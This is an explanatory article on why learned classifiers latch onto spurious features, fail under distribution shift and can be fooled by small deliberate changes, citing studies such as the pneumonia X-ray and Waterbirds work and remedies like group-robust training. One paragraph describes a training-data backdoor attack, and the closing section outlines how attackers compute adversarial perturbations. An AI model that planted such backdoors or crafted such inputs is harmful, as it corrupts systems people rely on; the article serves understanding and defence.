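# Why learned classifiers respond to irrelevant features and fail on unfamiliar cases, and what this means for automated moral judgement

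## What does a classifier learn, and when is a feature irrelevant?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a short description of an act "wrong" or "acceptable". To build a learned classifier, engineers collect examples, label each with the right category, and run a procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels, rather than writing the rule by hand. Such rules often work very well on cases that resemble the examples. They can also fail in ways that look bizarre to a person doing the same job, because the search may find a different rule from the one the engineers had in mind.

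### Fitting a rule to examples

In this section, $x$ is an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and $y$ is its label. Most of this research concerns neural networks. A neural network is a classifier built from a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. Given $x$, the network outputs a probability for each category, and its prediction is the most probable one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two categories tie as most probable. Training adjusts the weights to move this boundary until most of the examples lie on the correct side.

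To do this the engineers need a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gave the correct label 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, so confident mistakes cost far more than hesitant successes. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave the general principle its name, empirical risk minimisation. Among the rules $f$ that the network can express, choose the one with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

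$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The engineers really care about the expected loss over all the cases the classifier will ever meet, but they can't compute it because they have only a sample of those cases. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats the gap between this expected loss and the loss on the training cases as the problem that remains once training has succeeded. Engineers usually deal with this gap by assuming that the training cases and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. They shuffle their data, hold some back as a test set, and score the finished classifier on it. That score is a fair estimate of future performance if the assumption holds, but it may mean very little otherwise.

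### Cows on grass

The formula has no term for relevance. A feature of the input affects the sum only through the outputs $f(x_i)$, so using any feature that helps to predict the labels lowers the loss, whether or not it has any bearing on why the labels are correct. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that the optimiser likewise takes no account of which attributes are spurious.

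*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Suppose 95 of 100 training cows stand on grass and 5 on sand, while 95 of 100 camels stand on sand and 5 on grass. A rule that ignores the animal and outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 190 of the 200 training pictures right, or 95%. It will also score about 95% on a test set drawn at random from the same pool of pictures. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that 95 cows stand on sand and 95 camels on grass, the rule gets only 10 of 200 right, or 5%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

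Whether a decent training procedure would find the animal's shape depends on how clearly the shape shows. Suppose that, because of blur and odd angles, the outline points to the right animal in only 90% of the pictures, independently of the background. In 200 pictures, we should then expect about 19 conflicts between the two cues in which the background is right and 9 in which the outline is right. Following the background whenever they conflict therefore produces the fewest errors, so a network that learns to do this has minimised its errors as the formula specifies.

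Arjovsky and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape could be expected to score above 75%. Then they coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training batch and 90% in the other. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data, but only 17.1% on a test set where colour matched the label 10% of the time. A network trained and tested on the same digits in grey scored about 73% on both sets.

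Colour here, and grass in the cow example, are spurious features, which are properties that correlate with the label in the training data but don't make the label correct. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such features, works on the standard test and fails elsewhere. The digits were constructed so that the spurious feature was the better predictor, but real data often contain an intended feature that predicts just as well or better. Networks frequently take the shortcut even then, and the further explanation for this is called simplicity bias.

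### Which rules pass which tests

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. The next contains the rules that fit the training data, including those that amount to memorising it. A smaller set contains the rules that also pass the standard test on held-back cases from the same distribution. The smallest contains the rules that still work when the test cases differ systematically from the training cases. Shortcuts go unnoticed because they pass the standard test and fail only on these systematically different cases.

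Their own demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network easily sorted new drawings that followed the same pattern. When the researchers broke the link with position, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned to use position and had learned nothing usable about shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, one based on shape, one on position, and one that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No test on similar pictures can show which rule the network has learned. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by the same researchers, points out that shape and position are equally valid solutions under the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

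Several rules can fit the same training data, and the one a network learns depends on the built-in biases of its design and training procedure. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position in this way.

### The pneumonia classifiers

The best-known medical case is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

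A network trained on pooled scans from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two places, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data. The gap arose largely because pneumonia was much more common in one training source than in the other. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of scans carried the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from these two systems. It could do so from the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the image, and also from most other regions of the scan.

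The pooled network did detect something about lungs, though people often retell this as a story about a network that learned nothing about pneumonia. Tested only on Mount Sinai patients, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805, almost the same as a network trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.802). At the NIH the corresponding figures were 0.733 and 0.750. At Indiana the pooled network scored higher than the single-hospital networks (0.725 and 0.756). Pooling brought no real improvement inside either training hospital, and the 0.931 came mostly from comparing patients across the two, so the natural data show most clearly that the test score was inflated.

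A controlled experiment in the same paper provides evidence of actual damage. Zech and colleagues assembled training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of that fall is uncertain, but the shortcut explanation does predict a fall.

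*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example of this pattern. The team added abnormal scans from two outside collections to a Canadian breast-screening collection, while every normal scan still came from the Canadian one. In training, any trace of outside origin therefore perfectly predicted abnormality, but it was useless on the Canadian test set. Adding the outside scans lowered AUC on that test set from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. Although the team had processed all the images identically, a classifier could still identify the source collection almost without error.

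A network may encode the source of a scan without using it to make the diagnosis. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) trained a chest X-ray network to hide the source of its scans. A simple probe's accuracy at recovering the source fell from 98.9% to 85.0%, where chance is 50%, but diagnosis on a different collection did not reliably improve. To show that a classifier relies on a suspect feature, one has to change that feature and see whether the verdicts change.

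### Shifted, attacked, unfamiliar

All these examples involve distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later used on. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be written as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change. If only $P(X)$ changes, which is called covariate shift, the mix of inputs is different but each input keeps its correct label. If $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, the correct label for the same input changes. The pneumonia data probably contained some of both. Mount Sinai's patients were older and often too ill to leave the ward, and the hospital's scans were also labelled more liberally, counting as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

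The cow example shows that the distinction depends on what counts as the input. A cow on sand is still a cow, so only $P(X)$ has changed for a rule that uses the whole picture, while the relationship between input and label has reversed for a rule that uses only the background.

The cow classifier can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. First, it can rely on a spurious feature, labelling a cow on a beach a camel because of the sand. This can be tested by keeping the animal fixed and changing the background. Second, someone may deliberately alter a photograph until the classifier's answer changes, perhaps with changes too small to see. A low average loss gives little protection against this, because empirical risk minimisation averages over cases as they happen to occur, and an attacker does not pick cases at random. Third, the classifier must answer "cow" or "camel" even when shown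 a llama. This failure requires no misleading cue or attacker, and a rule based perfectly on shape would fail in the same way.

In practice, irrelevant features and unfamiliar cases can cause failures together. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that species classifiers for wildlife cameras sometimes fail catastrophically in a new region, and attributes this to both changed backgrounds and species absent from the training data. Attackers can also create a spurious feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) describes the backdoor attack, in which someone adds a few images with a small coloured patch and a chosen label to the training data. The patch alone then makes the trained classifier produce that label.

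### Irrelevant to what?

An example from Steinmann and colleagues suggests that inspecting the data isn't enough to tell whether a feature is spurious, because that depends on the aim of the classification. In a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, the waterbirds are mostly in front of water. The water is spurious if the aim is to sort the birds by their bodies, but if the aim is to sort them by where they live, the water is relevant and the webbed feet are the spurious cue. The photographs are the same in both cases, and nearly all the labels could be too.

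Researchers have tried to define a spurious correlation without mentioning anyone's aims. Under the causal definition used in statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. But Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that the height of the tide and the brightness of the night are related only because the moon drives both, yet brightness may still predict tides well. They surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that 4% relied on a causal definition. Much more common objections were that a correlation fails to generalise (44%) or is not relevant to the task (36%). Others were that it is harmful or that a person would not use it.

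Stability looks like the most promising substitute. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in future as it held in the past, and if the data come from several places, one can check which correlations vary. This improves on shuffling all the data together, and it would catch the hospital tokens, but it would miss the chest drain because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs by inserting a tube, which often shows up on the X-ray. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network that scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they tested a newer medical model, the gap was only 0.840 against 0.812, but the comparison is rough because they also found drains in three of five inspected images labelled as having none.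 Zech and colleagues observe that a classifier that relies on the tube might generalise well and still miss an untreated patient with a collapsed lung in the emergency department.

Once a classifier's purpose is fixed, whether a feature is relevant is a matter of fact. If the purpose is to find untreated collapsed lungs, the tube is the wrong thing to go by, and one can test whether a classifier goes by it. But the training set does not contain the purpose, and its labels give only hints. The five cows on sand count against the background rule, and if all 100 had stood on grass, there would have been no such hint. Even with those five, a network can keep the background rule and memorise the exceptions. A doctor can at least state the purpose of finding collapsed lungs in a sentence, but for labels such as "wrong" and "acceptable", people often disagree about which details ought to count.

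## Why does training favour features that do not matter, and can this be corrected?

In the cow example, the background predicted the label better than the animal's outline did, so a network that minimised its errors had to use the background. That doesn't explain why networks sometimes rely on another feature even when the intended one predicts the label perfectly.

### The simplest feature that works

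Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. To measure it, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each input is a list of numbers and each number is a feature. A feature is easier if it takes fewer cuts along its range to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. The easiest feature takes one cut, because all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below. A harder feature takes four, because positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, or "slabs".

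The researchers trained several kinds of network on inputs with one easy feature and 49 harder five-slab features, any one of which was enough to predict every label. They then shuffled a feature's values across examples, which destroys its link to the label. Shuffling the easy feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 harder features together changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence. Yet when the researchers removed the easy feature, the networks learned the harder ones perfectly from the same number of examples.

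In another experiment they added noise to the easy feature, so that no rule based on it could score above 95%, while each of the harder features (now with seven slabs) still predicted every label. The networks scored about 95% on new cases, and shuffling confirmed that they still used only the noisy feature. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings didn't help. In the cow and pneumonia examples, classifiers that relied on shortcuts still passed the standard test, but here the bias lowered accuracy on the standard test by five points.

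Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures when they placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Averaging several networks didn't make them use the vehicles, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs.

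But networks don't always discard the harder feature. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired digits with photographs so that the digit narrowed down the possible labels but didn't determine the right one. A 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats. When Du showed the trained network a dog with a 1, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time. It had used the digit to rule out "dog" and the photograph to choose between "car" and "cat", so it had learned a good deal about animals and vehicles. The complete neglect that Shah and colleagues found seems to require an easy feature that is almost enough to predict the label by itself.

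These datasets are artificial, and real photographs don't come with labelled features of known difficulty. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) partly address this gap in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They prove that if one cut along a single feature separates the classes, a very wide network with one hidden layer will ignore any number of harder features. They also find that networks trained on real photographs depend on only a small part of the information in the input, and that the part they ignore is enough to train another accurate classifier.

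In photographs the easy feature is often texture, such as fur or bark. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture than on shape, and that making them rely more on shape improves both accuracy and robustness. Shah and colleagues suspect that averaging several networks usually helps because it combines many easy, noisy features such as colour and texture, not because any of them has learned shape.

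Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, explain why a network learns easy features faster at first. Early in training, a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear formula. Each feature's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to the square of the feature's strength times its net agreement with the label, which is the number of examples where it agrees minus the number where it disagrees. Suppose that in 100 animal pictures the background is twice as strong a signal as the animal's shape, but agrees with the label in only 95, while the shape always agrees. The background's contribution grows at a rate of 4 × (95 − 5) = 360 and the shape's at 1 × 100 = 100, so the background's grows 3.6 times as fast even though it is less reliable.

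### A classifier with two weights

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that simplicity bias is not a full explanation, because a head start doesn't explain why longer training fails to correct the problem. The paper's own explanation concerns the rule that training approaches in the long run, which can be illustrated by an example with two numbers.

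Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The core feature, the one we want the classifier to use, is $x_1 = 0.5y$, and the shortcut is $x_2 = 2y$. Both are always right in training. A linear classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers with its sign. Multiplying the score by $y$ gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct and grows as the case moves away from the boundary. Doubling both weights doubles every margin but changes no verdict, so a fair comparison between rules fixes the required margin at 1 and looks for the smallest weights that achieve it:

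$$\min_{w_1,w_2}\ w_1^2+w_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.5\,w_1+2\,w_2\ \ge\ 1$$

The solution is the maximum-margin classifier, because the smallest weights put the training cases as far as possible from the boundary. For weights of a given size, $0.5w_1 + 2w_2$ is largest when the weights are proportional to (0.5, 2). Dividing (0.5, 2) by $0.5^2 + 2^2 = 4.25$ gives a margin of exactly 1, with weights of (0.118, 0.471).

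With these weights, the core feature contributes 0.059 to the margin and the shortcut contributes 0.941. If the shortcut later reverses, the margin becomes 0.059 − 0.941 = −0.88, and the classifier gets every case wrong. The weight vector (2, 0) uses only the core feature and would still classify every case correctly after the reversal, but it is about four times as long.

The two features are equally reliable in training, and the shortcut dominates only because its numbers are larger. If an engineer rescaled both features to ±1, each would contribute half the score, and reversing the shortcut would produce a tie. But the engineer would need to know what the features are, and has no list of them for a photograph.

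Gradient descent leads to this solution. With the usual logarithmic loss, each training example pushes the weights in the direction $y(x_1, x_2)$, which here is (0.5, 2) for every example, so weights that start at zero keep the ratio 1:4 from the first step on. In real data the examples push in different directions, but *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if some linear boundary puts every training example on the correct side, gradient descent on this loss brings the direction of the weights ever closer to that of the maximum-margin classifier.

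The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Once they are large, an example with a margin of 10 has a loss of about $e^{-10}$ and one with a margin of 20 has a loss of about $e^{-20}$, roughly 22,000 times smaller. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so training keeps moving the boundary away from them.

The result for linear classifiers only partly applies to networks. Morwani and colleagues rely on a similar theorem for very wide networks with one hidden layer, but that theorem concerns the largest margin for a given size of weights, which need not give the greatest distance between the inputs and the boundary. Shah and colleagues found that networks relying on one easy feature leave their inputs much closer to the boundary than networks using all the features would.

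### Memorising the exceptions

In the two-number example the shortcut never failed during training. Puli and colleagues show why even a few failures, like the five cows on sand, may not push the classifier towards the core feature.

One experiment used 1,000 training examples with 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label. Another was a shortcut ten times as large, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier could get everything right by using the first number alone, but gradient descent produced one that scored 100% in training and below 40% on a test set where the shortcut usually disagreed with the label. Training for 50,000 passes through the data didn't fix this. The classifier scored about 90% on new cases where the shortcut was right and about 30% on those where it was wrong.

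The classifier had fitted the training exceptions using the noise. Each example has its own random pattern of 298 numbers, which can identify it. If training adds a small multiple of one exception's pattern to the weights, with the sign of that exception's label, the exception's own margin rises by about 298 times that multiple, because 298 is the expected sum of the squared random numbers. The margin of any other example moves by only about 17 times the multiple, roughly the square root of 298, because unrelated random numbers mostly cancel. The classifier can therefore get the exception right with little effect on the other examples.

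Using the shortcut and the noise also takes smaller weights than using the reliable number. If only one of the 1,000 examples is an exception, weights with a total length of about 0.2 are enough to give every example a margin of 1 using the shortcut and the noise, while the reliable number alone needs a weight of 1. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature when the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large and the inputs contain enough noise. New exceptions carry new noise, so the noise patterns learned in training don't help to classify them.

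The standard dataset for studying this in pictures is Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, which consists of photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every training picture correctly and scored 97.3% on new pictures with the same mix. On the combination of bird and background where it did worst, it scored 60.0%, which is called its worst-group accuracy.

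Larger models can make this worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied model size on Waterbirds while giving each group equal total weight in training. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a small model that could not fit all its training pictures. Models large enough to fit them all had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, even though their average error was lower. The small model had to find a rule that also worked for the exceptions, while the large ones could use the background and memorise the exceptions. In simulated data, increasing model size stopped raising worst-group error once the researchers removed the spurious feature or made the groups equal in size.

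Giving the exceptions extra weight does little for a model that already fits them perfectly. Discarding examples from the majority groups worked much better, and a large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it. But shrinking the dataset or the model has a serious drawback, since good average accuracy comes from large models and large datasets. The problem can also occur in a small model, as it did in Puli and colleagues' classifier, which had only 300 weights for its 1,000 examples.

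### Equal scores, different rules

In the two-number example, the weights (2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.118, 0.471) all score 100% in training and on any test set drawn from the same distribution. When the shortcut is reversed, they score 100%, 0% and 0% respectively. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-back data, and shows that such predictors can behave very differently under distribution shift. In this example, the bias towards large margins determines which weights training returns, but in a real network the result may depend on incidental details such as the random starting weights.

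In Puli and colleagues' experiments with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, choosing training settings by the usual score, average accuracy, missed better settings that were available. The task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and blond men were rare. When the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy across the two hair labels, plain training reached 57.5% accuracy on the group it classified worst. When they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, the same method reached 72.8%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the results varied a good deal.

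### When more data helps and when it hurts

The usual advice for an unreliable classifier is to collect more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this will work. They treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts poorly. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the expected length, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

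$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible prediction. The first part is a fixed cost and the second grows with the data, so the best rule changes as $N$ grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to state and adds 0.5 bits per example to the description of the data. A rule based on shape takes 600 bits and adds 0.1 per example. A third rule also recognises which source each picture came from and uses that source's peculiarities. It takes 5,100 bits and adds nothing per example. The colour rule gives the shortest total description up to 1,250 examples, where it and the shape rule both come to 725 bits. The shape rule then gives the shortest up to 45,000 examples, and the third rule does beyond that. Adding data therefore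 removes the colour shortcut at first, but eventually favours a new shortcut that will fail on pictures from an unfamiliar source.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that carried a misleading colour and a small watermark identifying the source. They estimated how complex each rule was from how many examples a network needed to learn it. The predicted and observed training set sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. As the theory predicts, networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. However, they switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change. The theory also compares rules that use entirely separate features, while real classifiers often mix several features that are each partly informative.

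This account seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks kept relying on a 95% accurate feature when perfect ones were available. The noisy feature was uninformative in a tenth of their examples, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.1 extra bits per example. The two results are compatible if describing the slab rule takes more bits than this adds up to over the whole training set. Shah and colleagues varied the training settings but not the amount of data, so their results don't show whether networks would have switched to a perfect feature with a much larger training set.

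The pneumonia network trained on pooled scans from two hospital systems fits the later part of this account, since it could use the difference in their pneumonia rates to improve its predictions. More scans from the same two hospitals would not have removed that advantage. Scans from many hospitals with different rates would have made the hospital a less reliable predictor of pneumonia, and Marty and colleagues' formula predicts that such variety leads to an earlier switch to a robust rule.

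### Training for the worst group

If engineers know the spurious feature, they can build it into the objective. Group-robust training, known in the literature as group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, divides the training data into groups such as "waterbird on land". It then minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

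where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. By itself this has an obvious weakness. A network that has memorised its training data has almost no loss in any group, so the maximum is as close to zero as the average and there is little left to correct. Sagawa and Hashimoto's team therefore combined it with two ways of preventing memorisation, a strong penalty on large weights and stopping the training early. Their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were as follows.

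| Training settings | Plain training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Preventing memorisation made plain training far worse at classifying waterbirds on land, because a network that can't fit every example does best on average by getting those 56 wrong. Under the group objective, a network that can't memorise has to learn a rule that works for them as well. This reduced average accuracy only slightly, from 97.3% with plain training at default settings to 96.6% with the penalty and 93.2% with early stopping.

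The method also worked on text. In one task, a network had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction. Early stopping and the group objective together raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, from 65.7% for plain training at default settings. But someone first has to suspect that words such as "never" mislead the network, and every training example then needs a group label.

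### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining needs much less labelling. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, observed that ordinarily trained networks often learn features of both the bird and the background. If so, the fault lies mainly in the last layer, which combines these features into a prediction. Their method keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. In that dataset the background does not predict the label, so relying on it does not make the new layer more accurate.

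Retraining the last layer can only work if the earlier layers have kept the core feature. Du tested the method on the digits and photographs, where the digit had perfectly predicted which pair of labels was possible. Retraining raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, while a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.8%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) likewise report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They got better worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets by training the new classifier on features from all the layers. So retraining the last layer is sufficient when the spurious feature is strong but imperfect, but it was not sufficient for Du's perfect one.

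### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with the coloured digits, doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. It needs data from several sources, such as hospitals, with the source of each example recorded. It looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same final classifier is best for every source. A feature fails this condition if its link to the label varies between sources, but the chest drain would still pass because its link doesn't vary in this way.

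The method did well on the coloured digits, but the broader record of such methods is disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets and nine algorithms, including invariant risk minimisation. Plain training, carefully implemented, matched or beat the best reported results across all the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped to invent invariant risk minimisation, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

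Part of the difficulty is choosing each method's settings. Engineers would normally pick the settings that do best on held-back data, but they have no data from the unfamiliar source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a procedure for this choice is incomplete. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another possible reason, which is that adding a penalty for instability makes networks fit the training data less well, and this can hurt performance on both old and new sources. Giving up a spurious feature can also make predictions worse on familiar cases. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in the setting it analyses, relying on such a feature can improve predictions as long as the distribution stays the same.

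### Remedies without group labels

Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to making margins as large as possible, so they propose losses that stop rewarding large margins. These losses fall until the margin reaches a chosen size and then rise again, which encourages the same margin for every example. A classifier that uses the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong, so the modified losses discourage its use. In their linear example, with more examples than weights, they prove that a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the reliable feature.

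The best of these losses raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 78.7% without using group labels at any stage. A rival method, which trains one network and then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, reached 71.7%. On a collection of online comments, where mentions of certain demographic groups are a spurious sign of toxicity, the same loss improved worst-group accuracy from 60.7% to 67.8%. These gains are smaller than those of group-robust training with labelled groups. The theory also assumes that some feature fully determines the label. A bird's body does so in Waterbirds, but there may be no such feature where people disagree about the right label.

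Yang and colleagues look for the groups automatically. Because spurious features dominate the output early in training, the network gives different outputs for examples that follow the shortcut and examples that contradict it after the first few passes. Their method clusters the examples by these outputs and samples the smaller clusters more often. It can work without group labels, but it depends on the network learning the unwanted feature first.

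### Eight exceptions

Most of these tests include dozens or hundreds of exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried harsher conditions, closer to those of a small medical study. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two in each rare group. They trained a network on each dataset in the ordinary way, then applied several remedies to the network.

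In the easiest task, the network judged whether a small square was dark or bright, while the brightness of the background was a misleading cue. In the harder version of this task, with two rare groups, worst-group accuracy was 1.8% before correction. With correct group labels, last-layer retraining raised it to 4.8% and group-robust training to 50.3%. On tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differed in colour, the corresponding figures were 9.2%, 23.0% and 53.9%.

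Delzer and Bender tested last-layer retraining under unfavourable conditions. They had so little data that they reused training images for the retraining, against the advice of the method's inventors. The network usually classified those images perfectly already, which left almost nothing to learn from them. Even so, on a dataset of ovarian follicles with 93 images per group, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that dataset.

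Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method, with the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six of nine comparisons. It alters each image just enough to change the network's classification, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If only the background has become brighter, the label still holds, and the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. This raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3% on the squares, but lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2% on one version of the tissue images.

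Bender is one of the method's inventors. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The method doesn't require group labels or for anyone to name the spurious feature beforehand, but the teacher must be able to recognise the right answer in the cases the network gets wrong.

If a rare group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it nearly impossible to choose good settings. Group labels were also hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the network's classification, but it produced usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions, often after much adjustment by hand. In one set of tissue images, the tool picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures. In the photographs of blond and dark-haired people, where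 the intended spurious feature was gender, it often grouped the faces by background colour. The background was probably another shortcut, but Delzer and Bender could not measure its effect because nobody had labelled it.

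## Why can an imperceptible change flip the verdict?

The failures described so far were accidental, caused by a change of background or hospital. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to see. An attacker who has the network's weights can find one using the same calculus that trained the network, by calculating how each pixel affects the loss and then changing every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

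An explanation has to cover at least why such a small change is enough to flip the verdict and why adversarial examples transfer between networks. An image altered to fool one network often fools others with different designs or training data, and they often give it the same wrong label.

### Many small pushes

Early explanations blamed the complexity of neural networks, or overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is almost the opposite, and that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear formulas. A linear classifier's score is the weighted sum of its inputs, written $w\cdot x$. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$, it becomes

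$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta$$

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker does the most damage by raising every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering every input that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score then rises by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

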